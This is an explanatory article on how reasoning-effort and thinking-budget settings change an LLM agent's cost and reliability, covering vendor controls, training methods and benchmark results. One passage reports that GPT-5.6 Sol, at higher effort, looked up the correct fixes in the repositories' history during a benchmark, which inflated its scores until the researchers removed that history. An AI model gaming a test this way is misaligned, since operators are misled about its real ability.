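# Reasoning effort and thinking budgets: how the setting changes an AI agent's reliability

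## What are reasoning effort and thinking-budget settings?

Reasoning effort is a setting that adjusts how much work a large language model puts into a response. The operator (the person or firm running the model) sends a named level, such as low, medium or high, with each request. A thinking budget is a similar setting that uses a number to limit how many tokens of reasoning the model can write before its answer. Changing either setting leaves the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, the same. The model writes more or less before its answer because its developer trained it to respond to the setting.

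Operators mostly lower the effort level to save money or time. If they measured the system's success rate at the old level, it may not apply at the new one.

### Tokens, agents and reliability records

A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes text, typically a short word or a piece of a longer one. Vendors charge by the token. Before it answers, a reasoning model generates text in which it breaks the problem down and tries out approaches. The tokens in this text are called reasoning tokens, though Anthropic and Google mostly call the process "thinking". Reasoning tokens can easily make up most of the output. In a sample usage record from OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, as of June 2026, they accounted for 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens. OpenAI says the number ranges from a few hundred to tens of thousands, depending on the problem.

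The operator pays for all of this reasoning but usually can't read it. OpenAI hides the raw reasoning and bills it as output. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can all return a summary, but Google and Anthropic also charge for the full reasoning, according to Google's *Gemini thinking* and Anthropic's *Steering thinking*.

An agent is a model that works through a task in repeated steps, calling tools and reading their results. Suppose a shop uses one for refund requests. The agent reads the customer's email, looks up the order, checks the refund policy and then pays or refuses. The model itself can only produce text, so software called the harness carries out the tool calls it writes and feeds back the results. The harness also supplies the prompt, the tools and the memory. A trajectory is one whole attempt, from the email to the refund or refusal, including all the reasoning and tool results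 in between.

The shop trusts the agent, as far as it does, because of its reliability record: the documented successes and failures. There are two common ways to boil such a record down when the agent has tried things more than once, and they give wildly different impressions. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Say the agent gets a certain request right 90% of the time, and that the attempts are independent. Then for eight attempts:

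- pass@8 = 1 − 0.1⁸ ≈ 99.999999%
- pass^8 = 0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

Pass@k suits someone who can check eight attempts and keep a good one, such as a mathematician with a proof checker. The shop needs pass^k, since every refund goes to a real customer. Pass^k also drops more sharply when the success rate slips. If the success rate per attempt falls from 90% to 85%, the chance of eight successes in a row falls from about 43% to about 27%.

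That arithmetic assumes the agent has a 90% chance of success on each request. An agent that always succeeds on nine requests in ten and always fails on the tenth also averages 90%, but its pass^8 across the whole set is still 90%. Only repeated attempts at the same requests can distinguish the two agents.

### The controls

The thinking budget is the most literal control because it is set as a number of tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts a budget from 128 to 32,768 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts 0 to 24,576, where 0 turns reasoning off, and a setting of −1 lets the model adjust the amount of reasoning to the request. Google warns that the model may overshoot or fall short of the budget, depending on the prompt.

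A named effort level, such as low or high, does not specify a number of tokens. In practice it is used with adaptive thinking, a mode in which the model decides on each turn whether to reason and for how long, guided by the effort level. According to Anthropic, Claude always reasons at the top two levels, almost always reasons at high, may skip reasoning for simple queries at medium, and skips it for simple tasks at low. OpenAI's models also spend fewer tokens on simple tasks at every level, and Google calls the same idea "dynamic thinking".

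Switching reasoning off is getting harder on the strongest models. According to *Effort*, Anthropic's main documentation page on the setting as of 23 November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 rejects any request to do so, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 allows it at high effort and below. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol return an error for the level "none", but GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept it. Google offers a level named "minimal" on some models but says this doesn't guarantee zero reasoning.

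### Where the setting acts in one request

Take one refund through the loop, on a Claude model. The harness sends a first request that contains the prompt, the list of tools, the customer's email and the effort level. Anthropic writes the level into the prompt, so the model reads it as part of its input. (This has a visible side effect. Anthropic stores input that the model has already processed, to avoid processing it again at full price, and when a demonstration script by Anthropic changed the level from high to medium between two requests, the system could reuse none of the 3,546 tokens it had stored.)

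The model may reason about which order the customer means before it writes a tool call to look the order up. The harness runs the lookup and sends the result back in a second request, again with the level attached. The order arrived 40 days ago, the policy allows 30, and the customer claims that the courier was late. The model can reason about this conflict, or it can respond without reasoning. Anthropic notes that the model may skip reasoning at any level when a request only processes tool results.

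Next the agent might open the courier's tracking page. The setting can affect whether it does, because it influences the agent's actions as well as its reasoning. Anthropic says that at lower levels Claude tends to make fewer tool calls, combine several operations into one call, and act without first laying out a plan. So at a lower level, the shop's agent could skip the tracking page entirely, rather than open it and think about it less carefully. Whatever the agent does here becomes input to the next step, so two trajectories that begin with the same email can end up very different.

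Anthropic and OpenAI let the harness change the reasoning effort level mid-conversation on supported models, for example to raise it for a hard step and lower it for a routine follow-up. The wording of a prompt can also affect how much the model reasons. Anthropic suggests adding "Answer directly without deliberating" to a message to suppress reasoning on that turn.

It therefore helps to distinguish requested effort, the level the operator set, from effective effort, the reasoning the model actually did. All three vendors include a count of reasoning tokens in the usage data returned with a response, so an operator can log both, though the count doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning.

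### What the three vendors offer

The table summarizes the vendors' own documentation. Google's documentation is dated 24 September 2026 and covers models up to the Gemini 3 family. Google opened its newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, to developers and the public on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*).

| | Anthropic, 23 Nov 2026 | OpenAI, 22 Nov 2026 | Google, 24 Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
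| Name of the setting | effort | reasoning effort | thinking level |
| Levels (not every model has all of them) | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | minimal, low, medium, high |
| Default | high; medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | varies by model; medium on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | medium on Gemini 3.5 to 3.8 Flash; high on Gemini 3.1 Pro; minimal on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
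| Stated scope | all output: reasoning, tool calls and text | how much the model thinks | maximum depth of reasoning before a response |
| Separate hard limit | `max_tokens` | `max_output_tokens` | `max_output_tokens` |

Anthropic claims the widest scope for its effort setting. It says effort affects every token in the response, including tool calls and their arguments, and therefore works even when reasoning is off. It also calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", so Claude still reasons about hard enough problems at low effort, but less than it would at a higher level. "Every token" seems a little too broad given the same page's notes on individual models. According to those notes, effort barely changes the length of replies on Claude Fable 5.2, and on Claude Opus 5 it "controls thinking volume, not visible response length". The notes are therefore a better guide than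 the general rule to what effort does on a particular Claude model.

OpenAI describes its setting more narrowly, as one that "guides the model on how much to think". The level may still affect tool use, since OpenAI recommends "none" only for urgent tasks that don't benefit from reasoning or chains of tool calls. The scale for the flagship GPT-6 Astra starts higher, with five levels from low to max, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models also have a choice between "standard" and "pro" mode, which is independent of the effort level. Pro mode does more work per answer and costs more. A log entry that reads "GPT-5.6, medium" is therefore ambiguous because it omits the mode.

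Google describes its thinking level as closer to a ceiling, setting the maximum depth of reasoning before a response. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* treats the levels as relative allowances rather than guaranteed numbers of tokens. The control available to an operator can depend on the programming interface. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google lists low, medium and high levels in its documentation for one interface, but states for another that the 2.5 models don't support levels and need a budget.

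Level names aren't equivalent across models, even within one company. Anthropic calibrated the levels of Claude Sonnet 5.5 differently from those of Claude Sonnet 5, so the same name produces a different amount of reasoning. It also rates Claude Sonnet 5 at medium as comparable to Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high. A level such as "high" is defined only relative to the same model's other levels. If an operator leaves the setting blank, the vendor's default applies, and defaults can also differ between versions of a model.

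### From budgets to levels, and the limit that remains

Google and Anthropic both offered thinking budgets before they offered levels. Google introduced its budget with the Gemini 2.5 series, and *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, November 2025) presented the thinking level as its replacement. Google still accepts budgets on Gemini 3 models for compatibility but warns of "unexpected performance" on Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic now calls its budget parameter "legacy". OpenAI's highest level was xhigh in June 2026, and by November its list also included max.

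Google presents the change as a simplification, which it is, but a better reason for it is that an agent's steps need different amounts of reasoning. Looking up an order needs almost none, while settling a dispute about a late parcel may need a lot. An operator who has to fix one number in advance will set it too high for the first step or too low for the second. A level lets the model decide how much to reason at each step. The operator no longer specifies an amount, but this loses less precision than it might seem to, because models could overrun the old budgets.

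The effort setting is easy to confuse with `max_tokens` (OpenAI and Google call it `max_output_tokens`), a hard limit on everything the model generates in one request, including both reasoning and answer. Google describes it as a cutoff that the infrastructure enforces without changing how the model allocates its reasoning. A low cap therefore cuts the model off partway, possibly before any answer appears, rather than making it reason more briefly. The operator still pays for the reasoning. OpenAI advises newcomers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output, and Anthropic recommends the full 128,000 for coding agents on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

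The cap also doesn't control how many tokens an agent uses in total, because it applies separately to each request in the loop. An agent that makes twelve requests to process a refund can use up to twelve times the cap. Anthropic offers a separate "task budget" for the whole loop, but it is advisory.

The cap can also distort a comparison between effort levels. Anthropic points out that Claude is more likely to reach the cap at higher effort, so someone who tests high against medium under the same tight cap may blame high effort for truncated answers that the cap caused.

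### The shop changes one word

Suppose the shop's agent has run at high effort since the spring. Before launch, the operator tried it on 200 old refund requests, eight times each, and it got 90% of the attempts right. The log now holds a few months of live work. The bill is larger than planned, and most of it is for reasoning tokens, so an engineer changes "high" to "medium" in the harness's requests.

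The vendors regard this change as routine, but for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic advises stepping down to medium or low only where the operator's own tests show that quality holds. The shop hasn't run those tests at medium. Its model, prompt, tools and refund policy are the same as the day before, but every attempt in its reliability record ran at high. The operator now has to decide how much of that record still applies.

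## How does a model learn to reason more or less on request?

When the shop's engineer switches the effort setting from "high" to "medium", only the text the model reads before it starts work changes, and its weights stay the same. Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have described several ways to train a model to respond to that text, and the training method affects how the model behaves at a lower effort level.

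### The level is part of the input

The simplest case is gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the operator chooses one of three reasoning levels by putting a phrase such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the model's input. OpenAI trained the models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The models learned to connect each phrase with a different amount of reasoning. OpenAI promises only that a higher level makes the reasoning longer on average.

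Claude's prompt also includes its effort level, and leaving the setting blank gives the model the same input as naming the default. As of July 2026, Anthropic also added its own specialized system prompt, separate from the operator's, whenever thinking was active.

Some effort levels have different names but give the model the same input. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on company data tasks, ran each model at every level it offers and found several such duplicates. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash treat medium as high, so switching either one from high to medium has no effect on the agent. Gemini 3.8 Flash treats extra-high as high.

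Because the effort level is only one part of the model's input, other parts can reinforce or counteract it. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) measured this on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Asking the model to think deeply or to consider several approaches multiplied its reasoning tokens by about 15. The absolute increase was modest because the median without these cues was only 55 tokens. The agent succeeded in all 72 runs, with or without the cues, so the extra reasoning did not improve its success rate.

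The harness also influences how much an effort setting changes a model's token use. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, compares the same weights in three harnesses. On a software engineering benchmark, raising effort added far fewer tokens in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, than in DeepSeek's own. A reliability record that gives the effort level but not the harness therefore omits part of what determined the effective effort.

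### Stopping the model from outside

Asking for a particular length works badly on a model without the right training. *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (2024) put token budgets in the prompt and gradually lowered them. The output got shorter at first, but grew again once the budget was too small to be feasible. A request for 10 tokens produced a much longer answer than a request for a reasonable number. The paper attributes this to the model ignoring a limit it can't meet and returning to its usual long reasoning.

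Software can enforce the limit. The s1 project (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2025) ended a model's reasoning by inserting the marker that normally closes it, or prolonged it by adding the word "Wait". Similarly, when one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models uses up its thinking budget, software stops the reasoning and has the model answer from what it has so far.

This method is crude. Unlike with the later methods, the model isn't told about the limit in advance, so it reasons up to the cutoff as it would with a larger budget. If an operator lowered the budget, the shop's agent would begin the same long investigation of the late parcel and then have to answer in the middle of it.

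ByteDance's Seed-OSS models track their token use as they reason. A prompt in *HRBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for switching between reasoning modes, gives an example in which the model notes partway through its reasoning that it has used 200 tokens and has 800 left. A model with this information can plan around its remaining budget and may approach the problem differently from the start.

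Aggarwal and Welleck's *L1* (2025) put a target length in the prompt and used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and deduct points for missing the target. Current effort levels build on the same idea, but their training mostly penalizes each token used instead of setting a target length.

### A price per token

A simplified version of the training objective is:

reward = success − λ × tokens

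Success is 1 if the attempt solves the task and 0 if it doesn't. During training, each token the attempt uses reduces its reward by a penalty of λ (lambda) points. Over many attempts, the average reward is the success rate minus λ times the average number of tokens.

Now suppose that the shop's agent has two ways to handle a dispute about a late parcel. The direct strategy is to compare the order date with the refund policy and decide. It succeeds 80% of the time and uses 5,000 tokens. The thorough strategy is to open the courier's tracking page, find out who caused the delay, and check the decision against the policy's exceptions. It succeeds 90% of the time and uses 30,000 tokens. (All these numbers are invented.) The better strategy depends on the price:

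| Strategy | Success rate | Tokens | Reward at 0.01 per 1,000 tokens | At 0.004 | At 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 80% | 5,000 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Thorough | 90% | 30,000 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

The thorough strategy adds 0.10 to the success rate but uses 25,000 more tokens, so the two strategies receive the same average reward when the token penalty is 0.10 / 25 = 0.004 per thousand tokens. Training favors the direct strategy when the penalty is higher and the thorough strategy when it is lower. If the developer trains the model with penalties above and below this value, and the effort level in the prompt indicates which penalty applies, the model can learn both strategies and use the effort level to choose between them.

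So a lower level can do more than shorten the agent's reasoning. In this example the direct strategy never opens the tracking page, and no amount of trimming the thorough strategy would produce it. The size of the change in the setting is also a poor guide to the size of the change in behavior. Cutting the price from 0.010 to 0.005 leaves the direct strategy ahead, while a much smaller cut from 0.0045 to 0.0035 reverses the order. (Real training shifts the odds of each strategy and rarely makes such a clean switch.)

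### How DeepSeek sets the price

DeepSeek has published a version of this objective in unusual detail. As *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes it, a line in the system prompt gives the model a requested effort from 1 to 100. During training the model writes several responses to each problem at each of a few effort values, and the reward for each response includes a deduction for its reasoning tokens. The price behind that deduction falls exponentially as the requested effort b rises:

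k(b) = k₀ × e^(−(b − b_min)/τ)

Here k₀ is the penalty per token at the lowest effort used in training, b_min, and τ (tau) sets how quickly that penalty falls as effort rises. Each time the effort value rises by τ, the penalty per token falls to about 37% of its previous value. The total deduction is capped, and once it reaches the cap, further tokens add nothing to it.

DeepSeek's public interface offers only three levels. "Low" sends an effort value of 50, "high" sends 75 and "max" sends 100, so the name "low" is slightly misleading for a setting halfway up the scale. According to DeepSeek, values that never occurred in training produce amounts of reasoning in between.

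We can apply this formula to the invented refund strategies, again with invented numbers. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per thousand tokens at an effort of 50, and τ is 25. The penalty then falls to about 0.0037 at 75 and 0.0014 at 100. It crosses the switching point of 0.004 at an effort of about 73, so "low" favors the direct strategy, while "high" and "max" favor the thorough one. Lowering the effort from max to high would save some reasoning, and lowering it from high to low would drop the tracking page check.

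DeepSeek's reason for the exponential formula is that it should make the length of the reasoning predictable. The argument goes as follows. More reasoning on a problem helps less and less. A model that maximizes its reward should stop at the point where one more token adds exactly as much to its chance of success as it costs. If the benefit of another token decays exponentially with length, and the price decays exponentially with requested effort, then the best length rises in a straight line with effort:

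extra tokens ≈ (s/τ) × (increase in effort)

The value s is larger for problems where reasoning keeps helping for longer, so an ideal model would do little extra reasoning on easy problems, even at maximum effort.

Actual agents don't seem to limit extra computation to the tasks that need it. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models at different effort levels on four benchmarks. Even on tasks that a model solved at every level, it used more computation as effort rose, and they compare the setting to a fixed multiplier on computation. DeepSeek calls its own derivation a local approximation, partly because the effort instruction "can directly change the reasoning strategy". This happens in the refund example, and a smooth curve doesn't capture it.

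Developers differ in how they penalize token use. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling also has a continuous effort value with a penalty per token. Moonshot penalizes Kimi K3 for trajectories that exceed a token budget, and counts the arguments that the model writes into its tool calls. DeepSeek's formula counts only reasoning tokens, so a model could in principle avoid the penalty by moving work out of its reasoning and into long tool calls. Counting the arguments prevents this, but it also discourages tool calls that the task may need.

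### Separate specialists merged into one model

A few months before it published this formula, DeepSeek used a different method. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a mode without reasoning, a high mode and a max mode. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for the modes, each with a different length penalty and context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The max mode had the lighter penalty and the longer window. Its system prompt also includes an extra instruction that begins "Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted" and requires the model to write out every intermediate step and rejected hypothesis.

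DeepSeek then merged its specialists into one model by distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate teacher models. The student writes its own responses, and the training program shifts the student's probabilities for each token toward those of a suitable teacher. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers and doesn't list them, but they presumably included the effort specialists, since the finished model has all three modes.

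Kimi K3 seems to have been trained in a similar way. Third-party research notes titled *Kimi K3* report that Moonshot trained nine specialist models, each for one combination of subject area and effort level, and then distilled them into a single model. Nine would fit three subject areas at three effort levels, and Moonshot AI's *kimi k3 quickstart* lists three levels (low, high and max).

A distilled model's weights can contain what it learned from several differently trained models, and the effort level helps select which of them it imitates. Using the same weights at every effort level therefore gives an operator less assurance of consistent behavior than it might seem. For example, the low-effort specialist may have learned to refuse refunds based on the order date alone, while the max-effort specialist learned to look for the courier's records, and the distilled model would contain both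 habits.

### Why a higher level can do worse

These training methods don't ensure that each effort level can solve everything that the levels below it can. DeepSeek's method is the clearest example. Its training program scores each response against the average for the same problem at the same effort value, so it never compares a response at effort 100 with one at effort 50. If the model solves a problem at 50 but fails it at 100, training doesn't specifically correct that. Skills learned at one level tend to carry over to others because all levels share the same weights, but the training objective doesn't enforce this.

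The objective also rewards average success across all requests. Suppose the thorough strategy's 90% success rate averages two kinds of request. It succeeds 95% of the time on nine requests in ten, but only 45% of the time on the rest, where the courier's page is outdated and the agent trusts it. The direct strategy never checks the page and succeeds 80% of the time on both kinds. Training with a small penalty per token will favor the thorough strategy, which is better on average, but a shop whose courier's page is often outdated would do better at the lower effort level.

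Even an effort level that is better on every task will, by chance, fail some tasks that a worse level solves. Suppose high effort succeeds 90% of the time on each of the shop's 200 old requests, low effort succeeds 80% of the time on each, and each level gets one independent attempt per request. Low effort will then succeed where high effort fails on about 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of the requests, or 16 of them, while high effort will succeed where low effort fails on about 36. Those 16 are lost tasks, although high effort didn't make any request harder. Sun and colleagues found lost tasks at higher effort in their own comparisons, but they ran each agentic task only once per level, so they describe the losses as observed reversals and don't claim that the chance of success had fallen.

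Longer reasoning also fills the context window sooner, and an agent that runs out of room may never finish. In *Argo-Bench*, 65 runs exhausted the window, all by Qwen 3.8 Max, which has a shorter window than the other models. *Argo-Bench* gives this as one possible reason why some scores fell at higher effort levels, but each drop was under 2 points and within the margin of error, so the paper doesn't attribute the drops to effort.

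The training methods act directly on length, and length is what they control most dependably. The published scores are consistent with this. When DeepSeek tested V4.1-Flash on two coding benchmarks in three harnesses, token use rose with effort in all six combinations, but the success rate plateaued or dipped at some point in most of them. On eight benchmarks of single questions, accuracy never fell as effort rose. On Tau-Bench Airline, a customer service test and the closest of these benchmarks to the refund shop, OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b scored 32.0% at low effort, 42.6% at medium and 38.0% at high. Some of the drop from medium to high may be chance.

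### What the closed developers leave out

Most operators use closed models, and there is little public information about how these models learn to adjust their reasoning. Anthropic's documentation explains what each level tends to do, but not how Anthropic trained Claude to respond to it. OpenAI published the effort phrase for gpt-oss, but not the reward that trained the model to respond to it. OpenAI's guides for the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models and Google's guides for Gemini describe how to use the levels.

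An operator therefore can't tell from the documentation whether a closed model learned its levels from a penalty per token, from separate specialists or from some other method. They also can't tell which tokens the training penalized, which would help predict whether a lower level mainly cuts reasoning or also cuts tool calls. The vendors don't publish a numeric scale for the level names like DeepSeek's 50, 75 and 100, and they can change what a name means from one model to the next, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

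On a Claude model, "medium" may make the agent carry out the same investigation with less deliberation, or it may make the agent stop opening the tracking page. Reasoning tokens would fall in both cases, so the shop's engineer has to compare the tool calls in trajectories at both effort levels to tell which happened.

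## Does higher effort make an agent succeed more often?

Higher effort usually raises an agent's average success rate, with most of the gain between low and high. Going from high to the top setting adds little and sometimes makes the agent succeed at slightly fewer tasks. But the average doesn't show whether the agent will succeed at a particular task, or whether it will do so every time. The refund shop's monthly error count depends on the average, but a customer with a late parcel is affected by how the agent handles late-parcel requests, which can get worse while the average improves.

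### Average success

The most informative comparison for recent agents comes from Sun and colleagues (October 2026), who tested eight models, changing only the effort level for each and keeping the tasks, prompts and harness fixed. Two of their four benchmarks need a single model call per attempt: AIME 2026 (30 competition mathematics problems, ten attempts each) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions, four attempts each). The other two test agents: Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real software projects, from which they sampled 44 cases). Their budget covered one run per agentic task at each effort level, and they left out the max level on the four proprietary models because of its price.

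These are the shares of Terminal-Bench tasks that each model solved, in percent:

| Model | none | low | medium | high | xhigh | max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.3 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 62.9 | 70.8 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.7 | 65.2 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 74.2 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.3 | 57.3 | 64.0 | 70.8 | 75.3 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 58.4 | – | – | 71.9 | – | 71.9 |
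| Inkling | 42.7 | 31.5 | 29.2 | 36.0 | – | 37.1 |
| Kimi K3 | – | 77.5 | – | 80.9 | – | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.2 | 56.2 | – | 64.0 | – | 69.7 |

Excluding the "none" column, six models improved between the lowest and highest effort levels in the table, GLM-5.2 stayed the same and Kimi K3 got worse. The average gain was about 9 percentage points. Very little of it came from the last step, from high to xhigh or max, which added seven solved tasks out of 712 across all eight models.

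The shop is moving from high to medium, and the table's results for that step are less reassuring. All five models that have a medium level solved fewer tasks at medium than at high, by between five and nine tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same step made hardly any difference. In the corrected version described below, the five models together solved four fewer cases out of 220 at medium, and two of them did slightly better. Each of these scores is also fairly imprecise. For example, Sol's 85.4% at high has a 95% confidence interval from 77% to 91%.

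Claude Sonnet 5, Inkling and DeepSeek V4 Flash all solved more Terminal-Bench tasks with reasoning off (the "none" column) than at low. Agents with reasoning off often take more steps, which may partly make up for the missing reasoning. Another possible explanation for Claude's result is that its "none" runs were at high effort, because Anthropic's effort setting still applies when reasoning is off and defaults to high on this model.

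On SWE-Bench Pro, going from the lowest reasoning level to the highest raised scores by an average of 8 points after Sun and colleagues made the correct fixes harder to look up. In their first run, the average gain was 26 points, but the software projects still contained their own later history, including the correct fix, and GPT-5.6 Sol looked it up far more often at higher effort. Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted network access for the rerun, in which three of the eight models no longer gained at all. An operator who chose a reasoning level from the first scores would have overestimated how much higher effort helps a model solve the problems itself.

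Some of these tests' rules also penalize high effort. On SWE-Bench Pro, a run that passed but cost more than $5 counted as a failure, and Terminal-Bench stops an agent when a task's time runs out. An agent at high effort can therefore score zero on a task it would have solved with more time or money. This scoring is fair for an operator with similar limits, but the table is a poor guide to what the model could do without them.

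A benchmark score quoted without its effort level is therefore hard to use. Luna's Terminal-Bench score ranges from 39% to 71% depending on the level, which is a wider gap than the one between most of these models. The level can also change which model ranks higher. Kimi K3 leads Sol by one point at low, but Sol leads by nine when both run at the highest level tested. OpenAI published separate scores for each level of gpt-oss, and DeepSeek did the same for V4.1-Flash. When a developer gives only one score, the operator has to find out which level produced it, because a score at max is a poor guide to how an agent will perform at medium.

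### Studies that found less benefit

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a large project that ran many agents through one shared evaluation system, compared a lower and a higher reasoning setting in 36 combinations of model, agent and benchmark. The higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. The abstract describes this as effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which is too strong because the 21 include ties. Sun and colleagues repeat the stronger version.

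Fifteen improvements against 21 ties and declines is close to an even split, which is evidence against a dependable benefit but not much evidence of harm. The settings were also unlike the ones operators choose between now. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, the project compared no reasoning with a thinking budget of 4,096 tokens, which it called "high". Only the fourth model, OpenAI's o4-mini, ran at two named levels, low and high. All four models are well over a year old, and 4,096 tokens is an eighth of the largest budget Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts.

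The leaderboard's customer service results would be the most relevant ones for the shop, but they also contain a grading error. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, audited the published logs of TAU-bench Airline, where an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer. The benchmark grades a conversation only if it ends in one of a few expected ways. The leaderboard's general-purpose agent often ended its conversations differently, so the grader scored only 51% of them and the system stored the rest as failures. When Liu graded the ungraded conversations on the 41 tasks that use the booking database, the agent's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%. The leaderboard's maintainers reproduced the error and posted a warning in October 2026.

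The airline comparisons among the 36 used this agent, so they are provisional at best. An error like this could even make effort appear to matter when it doesn't. If an agent handed more customers over to a human at higher effort, more of its conversations would be graded, because a handover is one of the endings that triggers grading. Its score would then rise even if its work had not improved.

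*An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (He, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) tested two coding agents, Codex running GPT-5.5 and Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, on data from a word game played by small groups of people. Each agent had to write a program that predicted a player's next move or simulated a whole game. The researchers varied the effort level (three settings), the agent, the task, the measure of quality, the amount of data and the part of the data held back for testing, and ran each of the 144 combinations once.

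They then estimated the effect of effort on each of the four quality measures, holding the other factors constant. The p-values, which give the probability of seeing differences at least this large if effort had no effect, were 0.075, 0.108, 0.926 and 0.029. Because running four tests raises the chance of a false positive, the researchers required a p-value below 0.0125, and none met it. Still, all four measures trended toward better work at higher effort, and with so few runs the tests could easily have missed a modest real gain.

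The same paper also reports that more effort lowered "utility" in all eight groups of runs, significantly in seven. Utility here adds up the quality scores and subtracts money and time with equal weight, so it falls with effort even if the quality of the work stays the same.

Tests can also be too easy to show any gain. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, ran Claude Opus 5 at all five effort levels on two programming tasks, building the core of a business accounting system and a program for technical drawing. The accounting system passed 5 of 5 checks at every level. The drawing program passed 29 of 31 at every level, and then 31 of 31 after the researchers fixed errors in their own checks that had caused the two failures.

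More effort can't raise the score on a saturated task like this, where the agent already gets full marks, so the researchers are right not to conclude that effort doesn't matter. A saturated test is still useful to an operator who wants to lower effort, because the score can fall. Opus 5 at low effort did no worse on these two tasks, but this doesn't show that low effort would match higher effort on harder ones.

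### Gained and lost tasks

The averages above compare totals, which can stay almost the same even when the agent solves different tasks. Raising the effort level can make an agent gain some tasks, which it solves only at the higher level, and lose others, which it solves only at the lower level. On Terminal-Bench, all eight models lost at least one task between their lowest and highest effort levels, including those whose totals rose.

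GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest case. At high it solved 76 of the 89 tasks, and at xhigh it solved 73. The difference of three comes from eight lost tasks and five gained ones:

| | Solved at xhigh | Failed at xhigh |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved at high** | 68 | 8 |
| **Failed at high** | 5 | 8 |

Both levels were tested on the same tasks, so a paired test (the exact McNemar test) is the right way to check whether xhigh is worse. The test leaves out the 76 tasks that had the same outcome at both levels, because they can't favor either one. The other 13 tasks had different outcomes. If the two levels are equally good, each of these was as likely to be a gain as a loss.

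There are 2¹³ = 8,192 equally likely sequences of 13 tosses, and 2,380 of them have five heads or fewer. Counting equally uneven results in the other direction doubles this:

p = 2 × 2,380 / 8,192 ≈ 0.58

So if the two levels were equally good, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur more than half the time. Sol's drop is therefore no reason to believe that xhigh is worse than high. It doesn't prove the two are equal either, because a test on 13 changed tasks can detect only a very lopsided difference. Even a split of ten to three would give p ≈ 0.09, and only a split of eleven to two or wider would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05.

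Kimi K3's decline isn't statistically significant either. It solved 69 tasks at low effort and 65 at max, and the paper's figures imply that it lost ten and gained six, for a p-value of about 0.45. The evidence for some of the improvements is much stronger. When Inkling went from low to medium on GPQA, it gained 21 questions and lost 5 (p ≈ 0.0025). On Terminal-Bench, Luna solved 44 tasks at low and 63 at xhigh. It failed only 26 tasks at xhigh, so it can't have lost more than 26. Even if it lost all 26 and gained 45, the p-value would be about 0.03.

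The paired test compares gains with losses. It can't show whether a particular lost task became harder or was lost by chance. Finding out requires running the task again.

### Four runs instead of one

Sun and colleagues repeated their analysis for five of their eight models on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software engineering tasks, using data with four runs per task at each effort level. They counted a task as solved if at least one of the four runs succeeded, and as lost only if all four runs at the higher level failed.

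At each step up in effort, every model still failed some tasks it had solved at the level below. From high to xhigh, Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks and lost 12, so its total fell from 90 to 85. Sol gained 2 and lost 3. From high to max, GLM-5.2 gained 18 and lost 8. None of these differences is clearly more than chance by the paired test (the p-value is about 0.36 for Sonnet and 0.08 for GLM).

The paper calls this criterion stricter, but that is true only for tasks the agent usually solves. Suppose a task has an 80% chance of success at both effort levels. With one run at each level, the agent appears to lose the task 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of the time. With four runs at each level, this drops to about 0.2%, because the agent is very unlikely to fail all four runs at the higher level. If the chance of success is 20% at both levels, the figure is again 16% with one run but rises to 24% with four,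 because the agent has a good chance of succeeding at least once at the lower level and will often fail all four runs at the higher level. So in a set of hard tasks, we should expect some to appear lost under this criterion even if the agent is equally likely to solve them at both levels.

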